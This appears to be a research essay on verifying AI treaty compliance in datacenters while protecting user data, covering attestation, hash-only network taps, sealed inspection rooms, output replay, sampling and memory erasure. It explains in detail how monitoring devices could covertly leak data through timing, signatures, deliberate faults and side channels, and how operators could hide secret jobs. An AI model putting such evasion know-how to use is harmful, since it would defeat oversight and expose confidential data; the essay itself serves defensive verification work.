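
1. The TEE includes a hash of the security chip's public key in its own signed report.
2. The user sends new random numbers to both.
3. The user checks both signatures and confirms that the two reports agree on the software they both measured.

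If an attacker combines a TEE at home with a security chip in a real datacenter, their reports don't match. A prototype of this check was built on Google's cloud with Intel TDX. AMD's chips don't yet record all the measurements the check needs.

This means the operator must also trust the cloud company to guard the server and issue honest certificates. The researchers assume that the company would lose more in reputation and future business by attacking its own customers than the data could be worth. That is plausible for the drug company's lab report, but much less so for the weights of a country's best AI model, especially if the cloud company's own government wants them.

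Intel has proposed a simpler scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsement. As Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* explains, the cloud company keeps an inventory of its processors and signs a statement that a given machine belongs to it. Resetting the machine before a sale gives it a new identity, so the old statement no longer applies. Unlike *Proof of Cloud*, the scheme doesn't check the host's software. Flashbots, a blockchain company, isn't a neutral judge, because several of its staff worked on *Proof of Cloud*. Intel's tools were not yet available in June 2026.

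Chuang and colleagues mention the stricter option of accepting reports only from particular processors known to be in safe places. This would suit a monitor that stays in one room, because a key stolen from any other chip would be useless. The operator would still have to know where the monitor's processor had been before it arrived.

Running the monitor on more machines makes its result more reliable but the data less safe, as the Ritual employee points out in the essay. This applies to running it in several countries and to the reader's suggestion of a majority vote among five auditors' models. Suppose an attacker has an independent 5% chance of breaking each of five machines. The chance of breaking all five, and so falsifying the result without any disagreement between them, is 0.05^5, or about one in three million. The chance that at least one of them leaks the data is 1 − 0.95^5, or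 about 23%. The employee suggests splitting the data so that no single machine holds all of it, which would make the monitor slower and require more network traffic.

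## Recording traffic as hashes instead of content

In Cankaya's design for rival states, the inspector's network tap reads everything on a cable but may send out only hashes, and the operator checks each hash against one it calculates itself. The design therefore doesn't rely on attestation reports, which an inspector might forge, to control what the monitor sends.

Baker and colleagues describe an earlier design in which taps log random samples of the data itself rather than hashes. They suggest sampling because a single tap could fill a one-terabyte drive within seconds. The logs would contain prompts or intermediate results, so the operator would need some other assurance about what happened to them.

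### One request through the tap

Cankaya and colleagues call their version a Secure Gateway Device. They put it just behind the point where the provider decrypts incoming traffic, on the only permitted route between the AI chips and the outside world. The drug company's lab report would pass through it like this:

1. The report arrives mixed with other customers' prompts, file transfers and maintenance traffic. The tap handles all of this as one stream of packets, the small units into which networks divide data.
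2. The device overwrites the parts of each packet's header that a sender can choose freely, such as port numbers, and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. This protects the inspector, because a cheating operator could otherwise use headers and timing to smuggle out the results of secret jobs.
3. The tap hashes the contents of an agreed number of packets together.
4. The hashes leave on a separate optical fibre. In Cankaya's overview, the tap adds no timestamps because their last digits could hide information. Both sides record when each hash arrives instead.
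5. Both sides store the hashes. The operator also keeps the original data, or whatever it needs to reproduce that data exactly, and writes a manifest that matches hashes to requests.

If the provider also encrypts traffic inside the building, the device hashes the encrypted version, and the operator keeps the keys.

A single hash can cover traffic from more than one customer. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, and each packet carries one token, which is a word or part of a word. If the drug company's answer is 120 tokens long and the next customer's is 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. If an inspector later challenges that hash, the operator must submit both customers' prompts and answers for checking in a sealed facility.

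Cankaya wants the tap's circuits to be fixed and too simple to interpret what the packets contain, so that nobody could set the tap to look for lab reports, for example. But the inspector then can't challenge a single file and has to demand a stretch of traffic long enough to contain complete files. The operator can narrow the challenge by labelling groups of hashes "prompt completion" or "file download", but the inspector then learns more about what the datacenter is doing.

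### How the operator checks the outgoing signal

Suppose someone has altered the tap to send the lab report to the inspector's headquarters. A splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the operator an identical copy of the signal. The operator hashes its own record of the traffic and compares the results with what the tap sent. Any given input has only one correct hash, so a tap that sends the correct hashes has no room for other data. If it sends part of the report instead, the two won't match.

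A tap could still hide a message in the light by varying the gaps between hashes, or the light's wavelength, in ways that an ordinary receiver ignores. The operator removes these variations by passing the signal through its own equipment, which converts the light to an electrical signal and resends the hashes as new light, in batches or at random intervals.

The operator's equipment could alter the hashes, so a second splitter returns the re-emitted signal to the inspector's device, which compares it with the original. Cankaya calls this arrangement "watching the watchers" in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*.

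The random numbers for the packet headers need similar care. Each side's device first commits to a number, then both devices reveal and combine their numbers, so neither side can control the result.

| Part | Who relies on it | How the other side is protected |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing processor in the tap | Inspector | The operator recomputes every hash |
| Equipment that re-emits the hashes | Operator | The inspector compares the signal before and after |
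| Random-number devices, one from each side | Each side relies on its own | Both contribute to every number and see which one the gateway uses |
| Splitters, one-way optical parts and enclosures | Both | Either side can inspect them |

Only the parts in the last row need the trust of both sides, and they contain no computing logic. This avoids a shared chip, which rival states would probably reject. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

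In Cankaya's overview, the hashes go out before the operator recomputes them, so the check would detect a leak without stopping it. A 30-kilobyte report would fit into about 940 false hashes of 32 bytes each. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a datacenter with 100,000 chips might send 200 million packets a second. At one hash per 100 packets, the datacenter would produce two million hashes a second, and the report could be sent in half a millisecond. A terabyte of weights would take more than four hours, which gives the operator time to cut the connection after the first mismatch. Even if the report got out, the operator would know about the theft and have a recording of the false hashes, whereas a silent copy would leave no evidence.

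Cankaya warns that a device could also signal by making deliberate errors, each carrying one bit, and wants the two sides to agree on a maximum error rate. The one-bit figure assumes that the comparison blocks a wrong result. A false hash that leaves before the comparison could carry 256 bits.

The comparison covers only the fibre. The gateway has to hold packets briefly to release them on schedule, and a hundredth of a second of traffic on a 100-gigabit link is 125 megabytes. A technician who removed the device with that data still in its memory would bypass all the splitters. Data could also leave through the device's power cable, and Cankaya lists secure installation and power supply among the unsolved problems.

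*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from MIRI, where Cankaya works, covers hidden routes such as radio and power lines. Cankaya concludes from it that holding such channels below kilobits per second is much more achievable than closing them completely. Even at one kilobit per second, the lab report could leak in four minutes.

### Messages hidden in a signature

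A device can also hide a message in correct output if it has several correct outputs to choose from. The American cryptographer Gustavus Simmons called this a subliminal channel and, by the usual account, came across it while working on arms-control monitoring. A sensor on the other side's territory had to attach a code to each reading to prove that nobody had faked it. The host could read the measurement, but if two codes were valid for it, the sensor could send a hidden bit by choosing between them. With 1,024 valid codes, it could send ten bits.

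In *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (1984), Simmons imagines two prisoners planning an escape through letters that the warden reads. Cankaya and colleagues cite the paper as one origin of the "active warden", a device that rewrites traffic to remove hidden messages. Their gateway contains an active warden that cleans the packet headers.

The data being hashed fully determines a plain hash, so the tap can't hide other information in it, but a signature might let the tap do so. In Cankaya's overview, the taps sign their hashes. Many common signature schemes use a fresh random number each time, so one hash has an enormous number of valid signatures. The operator can check that a signature is valid, but without the tap's secret key it can't check how the tap chose the number. Some schemes prevent this kind of leak by allowing only one valid signature per message. Cankaya doesn't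 name a scheme in the overview, so an operator would need to ask which one the taps use. Cankaya and colleagues avoid the problem in their paper by sending only hashes.

### When a hash gives its content away

Even someone who could run the hash function backwards couldn't rebuild the 30,000-byte lab report from a 32-byte hash. But an inspector who already had the report could hash it to check whether the company had submitted it, unless the same hash also covered traffic the inspector didn't know.

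Chatbot answers are easier to guess because providers often send them one token at a time. In one common format, each token travels in about 200 bytes of mostly standard text. A model's vocabulary typically has about 200,000 tokens. If the tap hashed every packet separately, an inspector who knew the standard text could calculate all 200,000 hashes in advance and look up each token of the answer.

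Cankaya and colleagues calculate how much text each hash should cover to prevent this. They assume that the inspector has a chip as fast as specialised Bitcoin-mining hardware, which could try 5.2 × 10^20 guesses in a month. If each token is one of V possibilities and the inspector can make G guesses, a complete search can cover sequences of up to

n = log G / log V

tokens. With 200,000 possibilities per token, n is 3.9. Real sentences are more predictable, so they repeat the calculation with 1,000 likely choices per token and get about seven. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing 100 packets together.

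Ten tokens leaves little margin against a state, which can keep the hashes as long as it likes. By the same formula, a state with a million chips and ten years could guess text up to 9.6 tokens long. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because Cankaya and colleagues expect real guessing to run 10 to 100 times slower than Bitcoin mining. But 1,000 choices per token is too many for some text, such as a standard refusal or legal notice, which can be dozens of tokens long and still be easy to guess.

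Hashing 100 packets together gives much better protection, especially if they come from many customers. But with larger groups, each challenge brings more people's data into the sealed facility. Cankaya and colleagues consider the extreme case of a single hash for a whole month of traffic, which would force the inspector to check the entire month at once.

Neither publication proposes adding the random number that usually protects a commitment from guessing, and Cankaya's overview doesn't discuss guessing. Cankaya and colleagues point out that the packets often contain details the inspector doesn't know, such as the time of the response. The time offers little protection because the inspector records when each hash arrives. An unpredictable request number would protect better. The random numbers in the headers don't help because the tap hashes only the packets' contents.

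Adding random data would also bring back Simmons's problem. If the tap chose the random numbers, it could pick ones that hid a message in the hashes.

### The copy the operator has to keep

The operator must keep the original data, or be able to reproduce it, for as long as the inspector may issue challenges. If the data is missing or doesn't match its hash, the operator fails the challenge. Cankaya and colleagues leave the length of this period to the agreement. In an overview, Cankaya favours rechecking old records with newer software, because a cheater can't predict what future software will detect. Longer storage makes this more useful but leaves users' data exposed for longer.

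Storage cost is not a serious obstacle. For 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year of outgoing traffic would fill at most 1,260 petabytes. Hard drives to hold it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a datacenter. The inspector would need another 200 petabytes if the tap hashed every packet separately. Compression and larger groups of packets would reduce both figures.

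The operator could also save space by reproducing answers instead of storing them. Running the same model again on the same prompt can give an identical answer if the operator has recorded enough about the original computation. But the operator would still have to store the prompt, because it came from the customer and can't be reproduced. If a customer sent a lab report to be summarized, the operator could delete the summary but would have to keep the report.

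This duty conflicts with zero data retention. Neither publication proposes an exception for customers promised zero retention, and an exception would give a cheating operator an obvious place to hide forbidden jobs. A short challenge period would reduce the conflict but not remove it.

A court could also order the operator to hand over the archive. According to OpenAI, the 2025 preservation order did not apply to its zero-retention customers, but an operator under a hash-monitoring agreement would have everyone's prompts on file.

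Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the data's owner fears. A state that wants to protect its model weights loses little, because the operator has to store the weights anyway. A chatbot user who worries about the provider's own logs is worse off than without monitoring, because the provider must now keep those logs.

### What engineers have built

Cankaya and colleagues had only a software simulation of their gateway when they published the design in April 2026. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a datacenter carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,600 times as much.

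They expect hardware to close this gap, and most of the parts exist. They estimate that a reprogrammable chip costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits a second with roughly 13% of its capacity. Researchers at Rice University have built an active warden for fast links using a programmable network switch, but Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably need a warden with its logic fixed in the circuits, which nobody has built. The Frankfurt stock exchange already uses 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. Those devices are good evidence that taps can keep up with the traffic, but they capture the content itself, so they offer little evidence that a tap can keep it confidential.

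Price shouldn't be an obstacle either. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on a datacenter's outside links would add less than 0.01% to its upfront cost. Taps on the much busier links between servers would add about 0.2% to 1.5%, and would probably have to record random samples of the traffic.

Amodo, the hardware company with the pilot rack, has compared several kinds of tap for signal strength, reliability and delay, according to Cankaya's overview. It is now investigating whether passive splitters work on the fastest links under realistic conditions. A splitter diverts some of the light, so the receiver gets a weaker signal. If splitters don't work on those links, monitoring may have to rely on the outside links alone.

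Amodo's progress report covers the engineering needed for *AI 2040: Plan A*, which relies on taps. *Fides*, an open-source software project that summarises the report, lists new types of tap as "not started" and the devices for removing hidden signals as "not on track". It reports 17 pieces of work, but its totals by status add up to 18: four active, six not started, seven not on track and one uncertain. It doesn't grade passive optical taps or their installation.

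*Fides* also lists the work on making network traffic reproducible as "not started". Until traffic can be reproduced, the operator would have to store it in full. Cankaya's overview gives a more hopeful account and mentions forthcoming research in which special networking software reproduced packets exactly across several machines.

*Fides* includes a software simulation of a hash-only tap. The program commits to a simulated record of a chip's activity, and the inspector then chooses a small random sample to examine. In one demonstration, a device hid a training step among ordinary requests. Each of the 15 rounds had about a 46% chance of catching it, and the inspector caught it in the third. These results support random sampling, but they can't show whether a physical tap would leak.

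Amodo Design has made more progress on methods that don't record traffic. Its *Memory Wipes* reports hardware tests of erasing a machine's memory. According to MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, the company has also prototyped a device that limits how fast trays of AI chips can exchange data. Such a limit could block training while allowing everyday use, and it doesn't require a record of the content. However, it can't show whether a particular prompt broke a rule.

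## Inspecting samples in a sealed room on site

A hash can show that a prompt hasn't changed since it crossed the cable, but not whether the user asked for help with a weapon. To check that, a person or program has to read the text. In Cankaya's design for rival states, computers in a sealed room inside the operator's datacenter read only a small random sample of the traffic.

The inspector's computer in that room receives the plaintext and could store it for as long as it runs. This is acceptable because only a short verdict, in a format both sides agreed on beforehand, can leave the room. The operator therefore has to make sure that nothing else can get out, rather than find out whether the computer has saved the drug company's lab report.

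### What happens to a challenged prompt

The room holds at least three small clusters of computers. The operator trusts one, the inspector another, and a third party the last. They come from different supply chains, so a single flaw is unlikely to affect them all. Cankaya thinks the room could be as small as three server racks. Suppose the inspector picks a hash that covers the lab report:

1. The inspector sends the hash into the room over a one-way optical link. The operator watches the link for any signal going the other way.
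2. The operator supplies the traffic behind the hash, the matching entries from its manifest, and the technical details needed to repeat the computation. Each cluster gets an identical copy.
3. Each cluster reassembles the packets into the report and the chatbot's answer, and checks them against the hash and the manifest.
4. Each cluster runs the model on the report again to see whether it produces the recorded answer. This step is called replay.
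5. Each cluster screens the result. It might check that the model is on an approved list and that the answer doesn't help with a banned use.
6. The clusters compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves unless they agree.
7. The verdict goes out through splitters and re-emitting equipment like those on the network taps, so both sides see the same message.

If the clusters detect no problem, the message might contain only the hashes they checked. If they detect a violation, the message could include the hashes of the suspicious data but none of the data itself.

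If the replay gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the job, or there may be a technical fault. If the clusters disagree, the two sides have to investigate. This rule protects the operator's data, but it also lets a dishonest operator block unfavourable verdicts by making its own cluster disagree. Cankaya treats the investigation as partly a political question and leaves it out of the design. The investigation matters for retention because investigators may want to read the text that the room is supposed to keep inside.

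The inspector can bring in new screening software at any time. A small, simple computer can check that both sides have signed a program before it runs, so the operator has a chance to read the code first.

### Repeating the computation

Replay is meant to catch an operator that disguises the results of a secret job as a chatbot's answer. The hash proves that the answer crossed the cable, and replay shows whether the declared model would have written it.

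Exact replay is difficult because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101 after rounding. AI chips split huge sums among many circuits, which can change the order of addition. Even a tiny difference in a total can change the model's next word, which may change the rest of the answer.

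To reproduce the original order, the operator has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the work among chips, the software versions, and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chips processed together. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment. The operator can log just that number or save the whole batch. Logging the number is much better for privacy, because a saved batch would bring other customers' prompts into the room.

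MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a workshop paper in which Cankaya showed that an auditor with these details can reproduce a model's outputs exactly, even on different hardware. Cankaya demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a small model, with software that had not been optimised for speed.

Large models still need fast chips, which are too complicated for the inspector to secure fully. Cankaya proposes putting a small trusted computer in charge of a fast untrusted one. The small computer passes on the inputs but withholds the answer that the operator claims to have produced, so a compromised fast chip can't copy that answer and has to do the calculation. This protects the inspector from a false result, but it doesn't protect the operator, whose complete model weights are now in the memory of machines that the inspector controls.

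In the comments on Cankaya's draft, a reader objected that exact replay would force operators to freeze or re-engineer all their software, because a single unpredictable component would prevent it. Cankaya replied that common software for running models already gives repeatable results, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made the code for its V4 model fully repeatable. The reader conceded the point for everyday use but not for training, where each step depends on the ones before it and spot checks that take little compute are harder. Cankaya expects verification to start with everyday use, and would audit finished models until methods for training are ready.

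A correct replay doesn't prove that the chips did only the declared work. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could exaggerate how much computing a job needed and use the spare capacity for something else. They think this is hardest to detect when the program contains calculations that the operator never ran.

### How many samples are enough

Suppose a share p of the operator's requests break the rules, and the inspector checks n requests at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − p of landing on a legitimate request, so the chance of finding at least one violation is

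P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With violations at 1%, 300 checks give a P of about 95%, so if they all come back clean, the inspector can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of requests broke the rules. With 3,000 clean checks, the limit falls below about 0.1%. Cankaya's figures for other sample sizes follow the same pattern:

| Clean checks | Violating share is below (95% confidence) | Chance of catching violations that make up 0.1% |
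|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 99.995% |

The formula doesn't include the size of the datacenter, so a huge one needs no more checks than a small one. This is good for privacy because each request in a huge datacenter is less likely to be checked. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 chips answer 17 billion requests a day. At 3,000 checks a day, any one request has about a one in 5.7 million chance of entering the room, or somewhat more if each hash covers several customers.

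Sampling is less effective at catching rare abuse. In the same datacenter, 0.1% of a day's requests is 17 million. The inspector would need to check about 51 million requests to have a 95% chance of detecting a group that sent 1,000 forbidden ones in a day. Sampling therefore suits rules about large-scale activity, such as a ban on secret training runs, much better than rules about individual prompts.

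The formula also assumes that every check of a forbidden request exposes it. If the screening software misses half of the forbidden requests it checks, the inspector needs about twice as many checks. The software could also flag legitimate requests. At 3,000 checks a day, wrongly flagging one legitimate request in 1,000 would raise about three false alarms a day. Commenters on Cankaya's draft pointed out that a cheater could hide among such errors until the inspector learned to ignore them. Each alarm also puts users at risk by giving the inspector a reason to ask for more of the text.

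### Why a limit that protects weights doesn't protect prompts

No room is perfectly sealed. A computer inside might send data out through radio waves, vibrations or its power cable. Even a strict leakage budget protects large secrets much better than small ones. At a steady 1 kilobit per second, a trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter would take

(10^12 × 8 bits) ÷ 1,000 bits per second = 8 × 10^9 seconds

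or about 250 years. A short prompt would be out almost at once.

| Secret | Size | Time to leak at 1 kilobit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 1 terabyte | about 250 years |
| Weights of a 70-billion-parameter model | 70 gigabytes | about 18 years |
| The lab report | 30 kilobytes | 4 minutes |
| A prompt | 2 kilobytes | 16 seconds |
| An encryption key | 256 bits | a quarter of a second |

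A thief could shorten the 250 years by compressing the weights. Researchers have shrunk model weights sixteenfold with little loss of ability after some retraining. The same compression would cut the time to about 16 years, but the model would be long out of date by then. According to MIRI, Anthropic already limits outgoing traffic as part of its security for model weights.

A trade secret can be as short as a prompt. A company may spend millions of dollars finding out which training method works best, then describe the result in a paragraph. An inspector who already suspects which method it is needs only a yes or no to confirm it.

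MIRI's survey of side channels gives an idea of how low the rate could go. Without special defences, a hidden transmitter can be fast. Researchers have sent 100 kilobits a second through 15 centimetres of concrete using only the radio emissions of ordinary memory chips. The survey proposes metal enclosures, filters on power lines, jammers, sensors and surprise inspections. It relies on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the greatest rate C at which a channel can carry data:

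C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

B is the width of the frequency band, S is the signal strength, and N is the noise strength. A band one gigahertz wide is limited to 1 kilobit per second when the signal is about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion, so this seems achievable, at least for radio. The survey estimates that parts for the whole defence would cost less than 1% of the price of the computers it surrounds, and that the defence would limit leaks to a few kilobits per second. These estimates come from three weeks of research, and nobody has built the full system.

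Those figures are for the whole datacenter, where the worry is that an operator might smuggle out the results of secret jobs. A few kilobits per second are of little use for that. In the sealed room, the worry is that the inspector might steal data, including other people's prompts. Cankaya accepts that "even single-digit bits of leakage can be consequential" there. To keep a 2-kilobyte prompt from leaking within a year, the operator would have to limit leakage to about one bit every 33 minutes, which is two million times stricter than a limit of 1 kilobit per second.

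Cankaya rightly answers that three racks are much easier to guard than a whole datacenter, but a treaty covering hundreds of datacenters might need hundreds of rooms, and a failure in any of them could expose data. The operator would also want to control the jammers and sensors around the room, since it can't rely on the inspector's equipment to detect the inspector's violations.

### One bit from a deliberate fault

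An inspector's computer can leak information even if the walls let no signal through. Suppose it is secretly programmed to return the wrong verdict if the lab report names a certain chemical compound. The other clusters then return a different verdict, so the room sends out nothing. When no verdict arrives, the inspector outside learns that the report mentions the compound.

Cankaya counts each fault as one leaked bit, as with the network taps, and credits the point to the researchers Yen and Joye. The operator can't prevent the leak by blocking bad outputs, because a blocked output still reveals the bit. It also can't treat every fault as theft, because computers sometimes fail by accident. The safeguard is again a limit on the number of faults, agreed by both sides.

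Suppose they allow one fault per 1,000 challenges and the inspector makes 3,000 challenges a day. By Cankaya's count, the inspector could learn three bits a day without exceeding the limit. At that rate, learning a 2-kilobyte prompt would take more than 14 years, but learning a 256-bit encryption key would take 12 weeks. The inspector could learn more than three bits a day, because the timing of a verdict can also carry information unless the operator's equipment hides it. Cankaya leaves open what leakage, if any, from failures and retries would be acceptable.

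### Pass or fail: how inspectors measured warheads

Arms-control engineers have worked on a similar problem since the Cold War. An inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a real nuclear warhead, but the gamma rays that could confirm this also reveal secrets about the warhead's design. Their solution was an information barrier, a device that takes the full measurement and shows the inspector only whether the object passed.

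Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York built one of the first, called CIVET, in the early 1990s. Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues (2001), in *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements*, describe a gamma-ray detector connected to a computer with a single custom circuit board. The only memory was on four removable cards:

- One card held the program. Each side could compile the source code separately and compare the results byte by byte.
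- One came from the inspecting side and held codes for checking the program as it ran.
- One was for reference measurements, under the host country's control.
- One was working memory, which lost its contents when the power went off.

CIVET had no operating system, and its main processor was a simple chip whose complete layout could be inspected. According to *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification*, American officials used CIVET on warheads and their components in exercises and demonstrations.

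Sandia National Laboratories followed with TRIS. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes it in detail. TRIS had two computers in a welded steel case, separated by a steel plate about a centimetre thick. One computer handled the secret measurements. It could send the other only a numbered code, as light through pinholes in the plate, and the second computer displayed the corresponding message. A few keys and hashes also crossed the plate, but only before the secret measurements began. TRIS reached a verdict by sorting the gamma rays into 17 energy groups and comparing them with a stored template from an earlier measurement.

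The designers replaced the backup battery in the commercial measuring unit with a resistor so that the unit couldn't store data after it was switched off.

Under the earlier INF and START missile treaties, inspectors brought their own radiation detectors. Seager and colleagues concluded that the host had to provide the device instead, because they considered protecting warhead designs more important than the inspectors' confidence. Any hidden copy of the data would then stay with the country that owned the secret. The inspectors worried that the host's device might pass everything, so TRIS let them check its software with a hash and its case with a scanner that could detect holes in the steel.

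Even so, the first version had gaps. *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)* reports that the measuring unit sat outside the protected case, and that a programmable chip inside held data the software check didn't cover. Trail of Bits found a similar gap in WhatsApp's service more than two decades later. Sandia completed a second version in 2011, and *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) presents a third with the same division between two computers.

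Russia took the American devices seriously but did not simply accept them. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* describes how American scientists showed a Russian delegation a barrier that shut down whenever someone tried to breach it, then invited the delegation to examine the equipment. In 2001 a team led by a Russian weapons institute was still studying CIVET. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency also worked on a shared system from 1996 to 2002, but the project ended without putting one into use. No treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to verify warheads.

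Vanier and colleagues describe the Russian team's concerns, which explain much of the difficulty. A memory chip could look like a capacitor, a common circuit board part. A hidden battery could power a transmitter. Altered software might give a false result only when it detected a secret signal, such as a radioactive label on the container. The team proposed removing all permanent memory, measuring the voltage with the power off to find hidden batteries, and searching everyone who entered, including their glasses and hearing aids.

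Each of these checks looks for a particular trick, so a device could pass them all and still hide one that nobody thought of. Testing the device's behaviour has the same weakness. If a chip misbehaves only after receiving one particular 64-bit number, an inspector trying a billion numbers a second would need up to 585 years to find it. Taking a chip apart can reveal more but destroys it, so the inspector learns about that chip, not the one in use. Choosing at random which chips to destroy and which to install makes large-scale tampering risky, but it doesn't prove that the installed chip is free of tampering. Engineers therefore have no accepted method for proving that an electronic system has no hidden functions.

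Philippe and Glaser (2014) took a different approach for warheads, using detectors that contain no electronics and a test that reveals nothing about the design. A language model can't run without electronics, so the sealed room can't avoid them. Cankaya accepts that the inspector's computer may have hidden functions and tries to leave them no way to send anything out. The nuclear work supports keeping the output minimal, but it is weak evidence that the room would be secure, because CIVET had one circuit board and compared gamma rays, while the room would have racks of AI chips processing any text a user might type.

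### Where the room stands and who does the replay

*Verification for International AI Governance* proposes examining the samples in a neutral datacenter that both sides have verified. It makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that intelligence agencies and militaries will use AI for secret work that a treaty may need to cover. It still concludes that, with serious effort, states could verify rules about datacenter computing within a few years.

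With a shared site, the two sides would have one building to guard and inspect instead of a room in every datacenter, and neither would have the other's computers on its own premises. But the operator would have to send its data there, and Cankaya would rather not let even encrypted data leave the datacenter, though Cankaya does list a smaller number of shared sites, with a secure method of transferring the data, as an alternative. Both sides would also have to trust the same facility, which Cankaya's design tries to avoid by letting each side bring its own computers.

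*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, describes a different form of replay, in which the operator doesn't have to reproduce outputs exactly. The inspector's device records commitments to the encrypted traffic, and the inspector later picks outputs at random. The operator must then show that a permitted computation predicts each of these outputs well.

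Prediction is enough because, in information theory, an outcome with probability q carries −log₂ q bits of information. If the permitted model gives a word a 99% chance and the word appears, it carries only about 0.015 bits beyond what the model predicted, which leaves little room to hide anything. A word given one chance in 1,000 would carry about ten bits. This limits what the operator can smuggle out but doesn't limit what the inspector can keep. It may still help with privacy, because small rounding differences would cause fewer disputes.

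The paper offers three ways to do the check without exposing the data:

| Who repeats the computation | Who controls the enclosure | What this means for retention |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Inspector | No computer of the inspector's has to read the data, but the inspector's walls and sensors surround it |
| Inspector | Operator | The inspector's computer reads the data, and the operator guards the exits |
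| Operator, with a zero-knowledge proof | Nobody needs one | The inspector receives a proof instead of the data |

An operator who mainly fears copying should prefer the first arrangement to the second, because a hidden sensor in a wall is easier to find than a hidden function in a processor. The inspector prefers the second, because the operator's computers may give false results. Cankaya's room is closest to the second arrangement, with the operator's computers added as a check. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for a room if they became efficient enough.

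### Would the room leak the secrets that matter?

*AI 2040: Plan A* also relies on replay, and a contributor to the plan has said that only the inspector would need to trust the replay computers. One critic who worked through the plan's technical methods concluded that this would probably leak algorithmic secrets and sensitive user information. The critic worried that a new training method or a revealing prompt is short enough to leak through almost any gap, but was not worried about model weights because they are so large.

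The contributor agreed that this was a potential problem, but said that most of this information is supposed to be visible to the other side under the plan's default terms, so leaks would matter more in versions of the plan with less openness. The contributor also suggested further research on how far an operator can limit hidden transmissions from a replay computer that the inspector trusts.

This is a reasonable answer for algorithms, since two governments can agree to share their research methods. It is much less convincing for users' data. The drug company is not a party to the treaty, and its lab report remains just as confidential after the governments agree to share information with each other.

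Some researchers would avoid the problem by having the operator's own computers do the replay, so that the inspector sees only commitments and size limits. Answering a million-token prompt takes about two megabytes of input, besides the model itself, while training on a trillion tokens takes about a million times as much. An inspector could therefore tell large-scale training from ordinary use without reading the data. The method can't enforce rules about content, though, because a request for a nerve agent recipe can be the same length as a request to summarise a lab report.

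## Proving that a device's memory was overwritten

The computers in the sealed room hold readable prompts until something overwrites them. Eventually one will fail, and a technician will want to take it out for repair. Before it leaves the room, the operator needs evidence that the drug company's lab report is no longer in its memory.

A proof of secure erasure is a timed test that can provide evidence that a device's memory was overwritten, even if the device is programmed to cheat. The operator makes the device fill all its memory with prescribed data, which looks random so that the device can't compress it. The operator then requests the contents of randomly chosen locations and allows so little time that the device can only look up the answers. If a device with 1,000 blocks of memory secretly keeps old data in ten of them, it has nowhere to put ten blocks of the new data, and each request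 has a 1% chance of hitting one of those missing blocks. Passing the test shows that the old data is gone from this memory, but someone could have copied it earlier.

### From infected sensors to a timed test

The method comes from research on malware in cheap connected devices, such as sensors, that have no security hardware. Someone who wants to reinstall the software on an infected sensor can't trust the sensor to erase itself. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) traces the earliest software solution to Perito and Tsudik (2010). The checker sends the device enough random bits to fill its memory. The device stores them and returns a keyed hash of the whole sequence. The key is the last bits to arrive, so the device can't start hashing early and discard data as it goes.

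This scheme has two drawbacks. The checker has to transmit as much data as the device can store, and an infected device could pass the data to another computer and have it work out the answer. The checker therefore has to isolate the device, for example with radio jamming or a metal enclosure.

Later designs sent only a short random seed, from which the device calculated the rest of the data. A 2011 design had a formal security proof, but its running time grew with the square of the memory size. A faster 2014 design could provably erase only 1/32 of the memory.

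*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for complete isolation. It assumes only that any outside helper is too far away to answer before the deadline. The checker times each question and answer, a technique payment cards also use to detect when someone is relaying their signals from a distance.

Gil-Pons and colleagues compared seven erasure protocols on three small Texas Instruments controllers connected by Bluetooth. They found that all seven were practical, although slow devices took several seconds, and that no protocol was best in every setting. The largest controller had 440 kilobytes of memory, while one tray of a current AI server can have 15 terabytes of disk space, more than 30 million times as much.

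### Why a cheat can't rebuild the answers in time

In the main scheme of Bursuc and colleagues, the device fills its memory with hashes called labels. The labels belong to the points of a graph, a network in which one-way arrows connect the points without ever forming a loop. The label of point n is

L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pₖ))

where H is a hash function set by the seed, and p₁ to pₖ are the points with arrows leading to n. Nobody can calculate a label without first calculating the labels it depends on. The checker knows the seed and can work out the correct answers in advance.

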